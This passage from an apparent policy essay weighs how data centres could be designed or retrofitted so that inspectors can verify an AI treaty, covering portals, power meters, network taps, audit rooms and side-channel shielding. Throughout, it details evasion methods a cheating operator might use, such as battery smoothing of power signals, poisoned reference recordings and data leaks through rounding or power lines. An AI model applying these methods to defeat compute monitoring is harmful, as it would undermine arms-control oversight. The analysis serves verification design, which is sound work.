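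The ministry would also have to let inspectors check its deliveries. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, the host's escort had to satisfy monitors that a vehicle declared to be carrying no missile was not carrying one, and could do so by letting them measure the cargo space or the doors into it. Chips are too small for this method, so inspectors would have to open the crates or X-ray them, and a defense ministry might refuse both. Separate halls would not resolve that disagreement, so they look more promising for commercial tenants than for military ones.

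Separate halls would also make the building less flexible. An operator could no longer move racks freely to whichever hall had spare power, or send one repair crew around the whole building without checks. The halls also couldn't share backup equipment. For example, a building with four halls that each need four chillers might keep two shared spares, for a total of 18. Giving each hall its own two spares would raise the total by a third, to 24.

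Separating halls would take less additional work where designers already separate some of the equipment. Microsoft's halls already have separate power equipment, so most of the work there would probably be in the cooling, walls and corridors.

### A building with four halls

The following count compares an ordinary layout with a verification-ready one. Both buildings are hypothetical, and all four halls contain AI chips that the treaty covers.

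The ordinary building has three loading docks and two staff entrances. Each hall has two emergency exits to the outside and a door to the equipment room, where technicians service its cooling. In the verification-ready building, all freight uses one portal and all staff use one entrance. A solid wall separates each equipment room from its hall, and its openings for pipes are too small for a server to fit through. These counts exclude roof hatches and cable ducts.

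| Openings a server could pass through | Ordinary layout | Verification-ready layout |
|---|---|---|
| Freight doors | 3 | 1 |
| Staff entrances | 2 | 1 |
| Doors through equipment rooms | 4 | 0 |
| Emergency exits | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |
| Of these, in everyday use | 9 | 2 |

The total number of doors falls by less than half, because the building needs its emergency exits either way. The number of doors people use every day falls more, and those are the doors where a seal is useless and someone has to check what passes through. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. Nine posts would need 45 people, more than the INF Treaty allowed at a whole missile plant, and two posts would need ten. An operator that already sends everyone through one guarded entrance for its own security would gain less.

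Cameras could replace some of these people. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties and found that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For AI, it recommends continuous remote monitoring, with site visits as a backup.

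Recruiting inspectors with AI expertise may also be hard, since nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 or more. The pay gap should matter less at a portal, where inspectors mostly count equipment and check seals.

The layout matters more if three of the four halls are closed to inspectors. In the ordinary building, all the halls open onto one corridor, so an inspector on the way to the monitored hall walks past the other tenants' doors, and a technician could carry a server across the corridor without going near an outside door. In the verification-ready building, the monitored hall has its own passage from the receiving room. The inspector doesn't pass the other halls, and a technician moving a server to one of them has to take it back past a checkpoint.

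## The case for designing it in: power meters, network taps and audit rooms

Portals and cameras can confirm which AI chips are in a building, but not what those chips do. To check what they do, a verifier would need power meters, network taps and an audit room, which is a sealed room in the data center where computers re-run samples of the chips' work. This equipment is small compared with a data hall, and its position matters more than its size. A meter on the wrong side of a battery can miss a training run, and a tap is useless if another cable bypasses it.

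### Where to meter the power

A verifier could measure power at several points between the grid and the chips. Meters closer to the chips reveal more about the computation, but the verifier would need many more of them.

| Position of the meter | What its readings can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Campus substation | Total power from the grid, including cooling | Cannot show where a load is |
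| Feed to one data hall | Whether that hall draws more than its declared work should need | Small loads disappear within the margin of error |
| Feed to a row of racks, after the batteries | The rhythm of a training run, and roughly where it is | Batteries inside the racks could still smooth the signal |
| Supply cable of one chip | Whether the chip's work resembles what the operator declared | One sensor for every chip |

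A substation meter also misses power from on-site generators, so the verifier would need meters on those too, or on the feeds to the halls.

Suppose a verifier can account for the power on a 100-megawatt feed to within 1 percent. Up to one megawatt could then go unexplained, enough to run about 500 AI chips at 2 kilowatts each. The 1 percent and the 2 kilowatts are assumptions; a current Nvidia rack draws at least 1.4 kilowatts per chip before cooling. Five hundred chips are fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale computing, but the same 1 percent margin on a gigawatt campus could hide 5,000.

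If the verifier meters four 25-megawatt halls separately, again to within 1 percent, each hall could have 0.25 megawatts unexplained, enough for about 125 chips. An operator who put all 500 hidden chips in one hall would push its power 4 percent above the expected figure, and the verifier would notice. But the operator could still hide all 500 by putting 125 in each hall, which would stay within all four margins.

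If the four errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the combined uncertainty would fall to about 0.5 megawatts. The verifier can't count on that, because four meters of the same make may share a calibration error, and a wrong assumption about cooling would affect every hall. Metering by hall still makes cheating less convenient, because chips in four halls can work on one training run only if cables connect them, and inspectors can look for those cables.

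### The rhythm of a training run

Besides measuring total power use, a fast meter can help distinguish training from inference, the work of answering users' requests. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips running inference have no such common rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole data center's power feed could detect this rhythm. They simulated a site whose operator claimed to run mainly inference but was secretly training a model. The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so they used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the method detected it in at least 96 percent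 of five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32 percent because the averaging smoothed out the rhythm. Ordinary billing meters would therefore be inadequate for this monitoring, even if they were all in the right place.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The best one varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. But 25 of the 200 simulated runs would probably have escaped detection however long the verifier watched. In an experiment with a very small language model, the disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach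 the same result.

These are simulations, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center. Some legitimate work also has a regular cycle and could set off the alarm.

The simplest countermeasure is a battery that discharges while the chips calculate and recharges while they pause, so that a meter upstream records a steady load. The operator might have an innocent reason to install one, since grid companies dislike loads that swing every second. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a second meter between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery would also work, because its charging and discharging would follow the chips' rhythm.

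A designer would therefore leave an accessible stretch of cable between every battery system and the racks it supplies, with space around the cable for a sensor. Leaving space is better than permanently fitting a meter, which might not suit the coming switch to direct current. If manufacturers put the batteries inside the racks, though, the building's designer can't provide the right position for the sensor, and it has to go inside the rack too.

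### How much computing a power reading can hide

Even with a perfect power meter, a verifier can't determine how many calculations the chips performed. Energy per calculation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The lowest figure came from multiplying zeros in an 8-bit format.

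They define a quantity, β, as the most hidden computing that the power record can't rule out, divided by all the computing the machine could do in the same period in its declared number format. A β of 0 would leave no room for hidden work, and a β of 1 would leave room for a whole machine's worth. Their upper bound is

β(h) = min[ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between r_low and r_high of energy per operation, and the hidden work uses at least r_hidden. b covers uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it is not calculating, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared work's.

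The first expression in the brackets is an energy limit. A cheat runs the declared work on as little energy as possible, lets the verifier assume it used a lot, and uses the difference for hidden work. The second expression is a time limit. Hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so declaring more work gives the cheat more energy to divert but less time to use it.

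For declared work in a 16-bit format, the measured costs were 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden work in an 8-bit format cost at least 0.51 and could run twice as fast, and b comes to about 0.26. The two limits meet when the declared work uses 42 percent of the machine:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

This worst case exceeds 1 because the hidden work uses the faster format. It also assumes the cheater has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues built a real example in which an honest run and a cheating run used the same total energy, and the cheating run hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity. That is still too much for a verifier to rely on energy readings alone.

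The figure of 1.16 already assumes that the verifier can confirm the declared number format. Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own hardware, to measure what it really costs, would lower the bound to 0.34. But this works only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed. Without that, the bound stays at about 1, and no method of observing the clock is ready to use. (An antenna beside the rack might do it.)

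The lowest figures depend on assumptions about how the chip was used. If the hidden work is real language-model calculations like those measured, rather than multiplications of zeros, the bound drops from 0.34 to 0.071. It drops to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume the chip was in use throughout, which narrows the range for its background power.

All these measurements come from the energy counters built into A100 chips. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which add uncertainty, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the bound for a whole data center as an open question. A verifier should therefore measure the chips' power separately from the cooling, which is easiest if the two are on separate circuits all the way from the transformer. Re-running the declared work, the check that helps most, also requires a secure place.

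### Sensors on individual chips

The most detailed power signal is the current flowing into a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy on types of model it had not been trained on, although some ways of disguising the work lowered its success rate.

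A classifier like this needs examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of chip and probe but fitted a statistical model to recordings of work an operator might declare, then flagged anything that looked different. The full set of recordings covered 62 runs and 23.4 hours, including ordinary training and training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at the same time on one chip.

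The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, without having learned from any of them. Those windows came from the recordings Kimpson used to develop the method, so the figure may overstate how well it detects such training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time.

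Detection depends on the reference recordings, and an operator might tamper with them by secretly training while the verifier records. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, detection of the best-hidden training run fell to zero. The system still flagged ordinary training and raised no extra alarms on legitimate work, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and then test the system with training disguised the way a cheating operator might disguise it.

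The reverse mistake is easier to spot. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Real data centers run far more kinds of work than one small model on one chip, and the verifier would need a recording of each. It would also need more than one session of each, because in a rough check, references recorded on one day flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

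Covering a hall of 7,700 chips this way would take 7,700 probes, which would produce about 3 gigabytes of data a second at Kimpson's sampling rate. Putting probes on a changing random sample of chips and meters on every row looks more practical. The building would then need data lines to every row, a small locked space nearby to process the readings, and enough room behind the racks for inspectors to move the probes.

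### One request from tap to verdict

Network data can show which model was running and what someone used it for, while power readings can only suggest that something is wrong. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for two rival states that do not trust each other's processors. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical components, such as fiber splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

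The system relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request enters the data center and the answer leaves it over the frontend network. A tap on that link copies all the traffic, including both messages, and computes a hash for each group of data packets, and only the hashes go to the verifier. The tap does not try to work out where one request ends and the next begins, which keeps it simple and hard to attack.

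The operator needs to be sure that the verifier's tap sends out only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of the hashes to check against its own calculation. The operator's equipment also receives the light signal and sends out a fresh one, so the tap can't leak secrets in the timing of the pulses. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator passed on the hashes unchanged.

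The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and records which stretch of traffic belonged to which job. The operator can't rewrite this history later, because altered traffic would no longer match the hashes the verifier holds.

Weeks later, the verifier might draw the contract question at random and send its hashes into the audit room over a one-way link. The operator has to supply the matching traffic, the model, and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chips processed together. The audit room holds at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

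Each group confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reassembles the question, and runs it through the model again. The AI chips that do this never receive the original answer, so a rigged chip can't copy it. A simpler and more secure processor compares the new answer with the original. Software then checks whether the treaty allows the model and this use of it.

If all the groups agree, a short verdict leaves the room and goes to both sides. If there is no problem, the verdict might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. An operator who can't produce matching traffic has failed the check. If the new answer differs from the old one, somebody has to investigate, because the operator may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the groups disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and somebody has to investigate that too.

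Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for other engineers to criticize. Re-running a computation exactly is one of the harder parts, because small rounding differences between chips can change the answer. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the operator can hide information in them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second in this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Building design can't prevent this leak, but software that makes every calculation exactly repeatable could, and the paper reports good progress on it.

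The system also suits inference better than training. For inference, the verifier could draw a boundary around a few hundred chips and tap only the links that cross it. A training run may need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on the backend network, which carries far more data and tolerates much less delay. Designers could keep each cluster's backend cables inside one hall or one group of connected halls. The boundary would then follow the walls, and inspectors could check every opening in them.

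### How many checks are enough

The audit room re-runs only a sample of the traffic, so the verifier needs to know how much a clean sample proves. Let p be the share of traffic that breaks the treaty and n the number of random checks. A single check misses the violations with probability 1 − p, and all n checks miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The verifier can be 95 percent confident of finding at least one violation if that probability is no more than 5 percent. At the limit,

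(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If n random checks all come back clean, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than about 3/n of the traffic is in breach. Three hundred clean checks rule out a share above 1 percent, and 3,000 rule out a share above 0.1 percent. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data center, so a campus ten times as large needs no more checks for the same assurance, and the audit room can stay the same size.

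Even a small share of requests can be a large number. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. If a verifier checked 3,000 of those requests and found no violations, there could still be up to 17 million forbidden requests that day. Continued cheating gets easier to catch over time, because the operator has to avoid detection in every day's sample. After 30 days without a violation, the verifier has made 90,000 checks, and the maximum consistent with those results falls to fewer than 600,000 forbidden requests a day.

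The rule also assumes that a check always recognizes a violation. If it recognizes only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Re-running a request should reliably expose a false claim about which model answered it. But deciding whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose takes judgment, and the software could get it wrong.

Finally, the sample covers only traffic that passed a tap. A secret training run might send nothing out of the building for weeks, during which the verifier would have to detect it from its power use or from taps on the backend network.

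### What the taps and the audit room need from the building

Cankaya intends the system to be retrofitted to existing data centers, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but the designer of a new data center can still make the system easier to install and harder to evade.

The most important provision is to limit the number of routes for outside cables. Cankaya and colleagues assume that data can leave only through their tapped links, so every other line must have its own tap or stay disconnected from the AI chips. This includes lines for building controls, alarms and remote maintenance. An operator will probably want at least two fiber routes, so that one severed cable can't take the site offline. Each route could end in a locked room near the outer wall that otherwise holds only the monitoring equipment.

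The taps also have to be at the right point in the network. Cankaya and colleagues place their taps after the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic and before the network that distributes it to the servers. At a big site, they would probably split the job among many devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips. The building would then need spare rack space in every hall as well as at the cable entrance.

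Splitters are small, but each one diverts some of the light, and engineers are still testing whether the fastest links inside a data center will work with less light. Short cable runs with few connectors would lose less of it. The fibers should also run in open trays instead of under a sealed floor, so that inspectors can see their whole length. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to swap, because either side may want to take one to a laboratory without warning.

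Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing the operator's records for 100,000 chips would take at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million. At an assumed 1,000 drives per rack, that is 45 racks. They chose the least efficient way of storing the data, and better methods could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude, so setting aside a whole room for it would be unwise.

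Shielding should stop an operator from getting data past the taps by radio or along the power lines. For the data halls, Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a kilobit a second is a realistic goal, since most useful AI work produces far more data than that. He prefers power-line filters and radio jammers to enclosing every hall in metal. A designer can leave space for the filters where the power enters each hall.

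The audit room needs much stricter protection. Its computers handle the operator's models and customers' data, and a hostile verifier might try to steal them using its own machines in the room. Even a few leaked bits could matter, so the room needs full shielding, as few openings as possible, and guards or cameras watching the door. It must also be far enough from the outer wall that nobody can pick up its signals from the street.

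The room can be small, since Cankaya suggests that three racks might be enough. If they were as dense as current Nvidia racks, they would need a little over 300 kilowatts of power, about 3 percent of what one of Microsoft's halls supplies, and liquid cooling to match. The pipes and power cables have to pass through the shielding, and each could leak information. Cankaya leaves open how to power the room securely, so the designer would have to allow space for filters, and perhaps for separate batteries, without yet knowing their size.

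## The case for retrofitting existing data centers

Supporters of retrofitting want much the same taps, sensors and audit rooms, but they expect verifiers to install them in whatever data centers exist when governments sign a treaty. Their main concern is speed, because if a treaty came suddenly, verifiers would have to start with chips already running in unprepared buildings.

Cankaya therefore wants a system that verifiers can deploy within weeks or months. That rules out waiting for AI chips with built-in monitors, which would take years to arrive. It also rules out unproven technology, so the parts should come off the shelf, from suppliers that can quickly make more. He sets a cost limit of 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally 1 percent, because he expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on it. (He thinks that avoiding an AI catastrophe would justify paying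 far more.)

Both sides would also have to trust any new chips. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states can trust, and Cankaya reports that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. With devices added to existing data centers, each side can use its own processors and compare results. If the treaty's rules change, the audit room's computers can run new software on the old records.

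### The Berkeley workshop and two pilots

About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and nonprofits discussed this approach at a two-day workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that they mostly agreed on a minimum system, in which the operator declares its work and the verifier checks it using devices added outside the chips and a small verification cluster, much like the audit room. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar combination of special-purpose devices in ordinary data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified.

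The participants thought it would be especially hard to move confidential data into the verification cluster and to keep people away from sensitive equipment. Off-the-shelf parts don't solve either problem, and both depend partly on the site.

Two companies have started pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a system of network taps and re-run computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to verifiably wipe a server's memory. It says the work is under way and has not yet reported results.

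The other pilot puts more emphasis on adversarial testing. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the startup Lucid Computing, sets out an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid is retrofitting two servers with eight H100s each while they handle real work. An added circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's built-in software and signs its power readings. A special network card limits and records traffic. Together with security features in the processors, the board and card should confirm where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

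The institute's team will try to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. Lucid's targets include estimating computing from power use to within 10 percent, noticing if someone moves the chips, and fixing every serious vulnerability the team finds. This pilot has no results yet either.

Lucid's equipment goes into the servers, so it needs almost nothing from the building. But it relies partly on security features in commercial processors, which Cankaya does not expect rival states to trust. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty. It expects the hardest parts of scaling up from sixteen chips to 100,000 to be handling the number of devices and confirming that they are correctly installed. The building matters most for tap installation, physical security and audits, and Lucid cites a progress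 review by Amodo that rates all three as not on track.

### What the taps would cost

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the price of the taps, starting with the frontend links to the outside. He takes a block of 256 H100s serving a chatbot. They write about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each token travels in formatting text that brings it to about 250 bytes:

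385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second

A site with 200,000 chips has about 780 such blocks, so it would send out roughly 600 gigabits a second. Real traffic includes much besides chatbot answers, so Cankaya multiplies this by 100. The result would fill 150 links of 400 gigabits a second. Each link needs a processor at $5,000 and two transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each:

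150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

xAI's Colossus 1 has about 200,000 chips and cost around $9.3 billion, so the taps would add about 0.01 percent. The factor of 100 is a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what real AI data centers send and receive. Even if traffic were ten times higher again, though, the parts would cost only about 0.1 percent. The estimate leaves out the physical security that would stop an operator from running another cable around the taps.

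Taps inside the data center cost more because they have to handle far more data.

| Position of the taps | What they record | Parts, as a share of the data center's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside | Requests, answers and commands | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Which models and data the chips load and save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Backend network between blocks | Random samples of training traffic | About 0.2% |
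| Backend network within blocks | Samples of traffic between smaller groups of chips | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper wiring inside a rack | Traffic between neighboring chips | No estimate |

An appendix gives a higher range for the storage network, 0.6 to 0.75 percent. The parts Cankaya lists total $35,000 to $60,000 for a block that costs about $12 million, which supports the lower range. Replacing unsuitable transceivers would add about $40,000, bringing the total to between 0.6 and 0.8 percent of the block's cost.

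The backend links leaving one block can carry more than 200,000 gigabits a second, too much to store. Cankaya would put a splitter on every link and use an optical switch to send the traffic from one link, chosen at random, to a recorder. The recorder would capture only about 0.01 percent of the traffic, but the operator couldn't predict which part. He estimates that the equipment for one block would cost about $25,000.

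Whether a splitter works depends on the type of fiber. Single-mode fiber, which operators use for longer distances, generally has enough light to spare for a tap that diverts 5 or 10 percent of it. Multimode fiber, a cheaper kind for short distances, generally does not, so tapping those links would require the operator to replace both the fiber and the transceivers, though only at one level of the network. Even on single-mode links, Cankaya expects a 10 percent tap to cause measurably more failures across a large site. Measurements from Meta's data centers show that some links already receive much less light than others.

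Splitters do not work on copper. The chips in a current Nvidia rack communicate over copper, and recording that traffic would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, plus at least a year before manufacturing could begin. As racks grow, more work will stay on copper. Google's clusters pose a similar problem. They can link more than 9,000 chips with optical connections that are difficult to tap, and an entire frontier training run could finish without any data crossing a tap outside the cluster. A better building would not solve either problem, because both come from the computing equipment.

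The supply of optical switches is another limit. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, according to Cankaya. At one switch for every 256 chips, that would require about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and production will pass 50,000 by 2029 according to one forecast. Cankaya thinks they could make more if customers wanted them. In his schedule, taps on the outside links come first, the storage network follows within months or a year, and the backend takes several years unless governments treat it as urgent. A retrofit in "weeks or months" is therefore plausible for the outside links but not for the complete system.

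### Closing the side channels

Taps also fail if the operator can send data around them by radio, sound or the power lines. In published experiments, ordinary memory chips have sent 100 kilobits a second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall, and purpose-built devices have sent 17 megabits a second as sound through 6 centimeters of steel. Cankaya surveyed defenses against such channels in a three-week study, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026).

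The study aims to reduce leaks to a few kilobits a second, since eliminating them would be much more expensive. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The limit on any channel comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the most information the channel can carry per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal compared with the noise. To limit a radio band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the verifier has to keep the signal below about a millionth of the noise. An enclosure weakens the signal and a jammer adds noise, so neither has to achieve this ratio alone.

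The study applies its defenses to blocks of eight Nvidia racks. It does not assess particular buildings, so the last column here is inferred from how data halls are laid out.

| Measure | What it blocks | Likely difficulty in an existing hall |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet-metal enclosure with doors and angled openings for cables, water and air | Radio and airborne sound | Pipes, cable trays or air ducts may be in the way |
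| Jammers, with antennas that listen for hidden signals | Radio | Little, once the enclosure is up |
| Metal sheets and air gaps between racks | Short-range radio, and vibration from rack to rack | Crews have to move tightly packed racks apart |
| Filters and noise generators on power cables | Signals in the wiring | Electricians have to disconnect the cables |
| Grounded pipes, and a clear tank where cooling water falls through air | Sound and electrical signals in the water, and hidden cables | Someone has to drain and cut into the cooling loop |
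| Vibration mounts, with glass and metal plates under the racks | Sound through the floor, and drilling from below | Crews have to lift every rack |
| Devices at the enclosure wall that receive optical signals and send them out afresh | Extra signals hidden in the fiber | Links go down during installation |

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks at $4 million each. The steel for the enclosure costs $310 to $445 before fabrication. The power filters are probably the most expensive item and the hardest to price, because suppliers make them mostly by hand and to order.

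Even good filters leave a gap at low frequencies. According to the study's calculations, a gap 10 kilohertz wide could carry between 10 and 67 kilobits a second on each cable. The 64 power cables in eight racks could together leak up to 4.3 megabits a second, so the verifier also has to add electrical noise.

Re-sending the optical signals is cheap for inference, which needs only a handful of transceivers per block. Training could need hundreds, which the study estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of what the servers cost. That alone could exceed Cankaya's 1 percent target.

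Guards and inspections add to the cost. Inspectors would take some racks apart to look for hidden transmitters, and dismantling ten could destroy $40 million of hardware. Nobody has built the full set of defenses, and the study recommends that treaty members have a prototype attacked before relying on it. The cost case for retrofitting also depends heavily on one researcher, Cankaya, who wrote the tap estimates and the side-channel study and designed the system they are meant to serve.

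### Which parts depend on the building

The taps on outside links depend least on the building. Their parts would fit in a few racks near where the cables enter. Clamp-on power sensors and Lucid's server equipment also need little from the building. However, the verifier has to know where every outside cable runs, and in a finished building some may be behind walls or under floors. The side-channel study acknowledges that inspectors can check standard server parts against their specifications more easily than a building's structure.

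The side-channel defenses depend much more on free space. Suppose racks are 60 centimeters wide and each needs a 10-centimeter gap. Eight racks that now fill a 4.8-meter row would need 5.5 meters, so the operator would have to remove or relocate one of them. That rack is worth $4 million, far more than the $150,000 for the defenses. Some older halls would have plenty of room, because a hall planned for 10-kilowatt racks runs out of power long before 100-kilowatt racks fill the floor. A hall built for AI is likely to have less free space.

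Downtime could also cost more than parts. Cankaya estimates that a block of 256 chips could earn $100,000 a day from inference. The block's share of the $885,000 for outside taps is about $1,130. If installation stopped the block for one day, the lost revenue would be almost 90 times the price of the equipment. Operators could avoid much of this downtime by working on one of two duplicate links at a time, but they can't lift a rack or drain its cooling loop while the rack is running.

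An existing building could probably spare the power for an audit room, but it may not have a suitable space far enough from the outer wall. Several data centers could share an audit facility instead. Cankaya would then need a secure way to move confidential data out of each site, and operators may prefer that the data never leave.

Better cryptography might remove the need for the room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 28 chips could complete 3,000 such proofs in a day, though frontier models are much larger and would take longer to prove. Cankaya has since written that he underestimated how soon such proofs would be practical, and that less invasive alternatives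 to network taps also look promising. His design from earlier in 2026 is already out of date, which is a good reason not to tailor a building too closely to it.

Physical security is the most important assumption. Cankaya requires continuous monitoring of the perimeter, of everyone who enters or leaves, and of the equipment they touch. This is close to the portal system that supporters of early design want to build into new data centers. Adding taps to a building with several docks and a mix of tenants would not provide this monitoring. Cankaya also lists as open questions how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

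Other objections apply to both old and new buildings. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cankaya's draft argued that requiring all of an operator's software to give exactly repeatable results would slow legitimate work and push it to unmonitored sites. Cankaya replied that much inference software is already repeatable, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. The reader also warned that frequent false alarms could teach verifiers to ignore real violations.

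### Installing equipment when operators replace chips

Operators replace AI chips every few years, and monitoring is cheaper to install during a replacement. Crews are already removing the old racks and reconnecting the cooling and cables, and the hall loses computing time anyway. The crews could then space the racks farther apart, put plates under them and fit the power filters with little extra disruption.

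Cankaya's figures for the backend network support this. Fiber and transceivers that work with taps add about 0.1 percent to a data center's cost if the operator specifies them when ordering, and about 1 percent if it has to replace working ones later. For a site as expensive as Colossus 1, that is roughly $9 million versus $93 million. Most of the saving comes from ordering the right equipment the first time, which an operator can do in an old building as well as a new one. The industry is also moving toward single-mode fiber for its own reasons, so some operators may buy suitable links anyway.

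Replacing chips won't move a loading dock or create a separate corridor, however. The replacement also may not happen when verifiers need access. An operator can keep old chips running while it puts new ones in another building, and a treaty that restricts purchases of AI chips could delay the next replacement. Operators would avoid this timing problem for the backend links if they ordered suitable fiber and transceivers with every new cluster from now on.

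## The case against building in access before there is a treaty

Fiber that can take a network tap still carries data if nobody taps it, so an operator loses little by ordering it early. Rooms, separate corridors and monitoring equipment are harder to justify without a treaty, because the eventual rules might require something else, a spy might use the access before inspectors do, or the monitoring might never begin.

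### Rules nobody has written

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government was judging how much doubt it could accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. Any work already done to prepare a test site for those inspections would have been wasted.

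An AI treaty could surprise its planners in the same way. Daley's own example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Daley calls this a deliberately demanding case, yet it might not need a permanent audit room. Other rules would make different demands on the building, as these examples suggest:

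| Possible rule | What the verifier would mainly check | What it would need most from the building |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the number of AI chips | Chips entering and leaving | A portal and a receiving room |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Power use and traffic between chips | Good meter positions, and backend cables that stay within one hall |
| Safety tests before a model's wide release | Which model answers users | Few cable entrances, and an audit room |

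Nobody knows who would do the checking, either. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes writers on AI for confusing two kinds of nuclear verification, IAEA safeguards and arms control. In arms control, states check each other under rules they have negotiated. Those checks can be as intrusive as they were under the INF Treaty or entirely remote, like the sensor network set up to detect nuclear tests. Resident inspectors need a building at the gate, while a remote system might need only a cabinet and a data line.

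Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics annoying but critical. A definition could easily change what a building needs. For example, if a treaty counts further training of an existing model as a new training run, the verifier has to detect much smaller jobs, and a meter that covers a whole hall may no longer be good enough.

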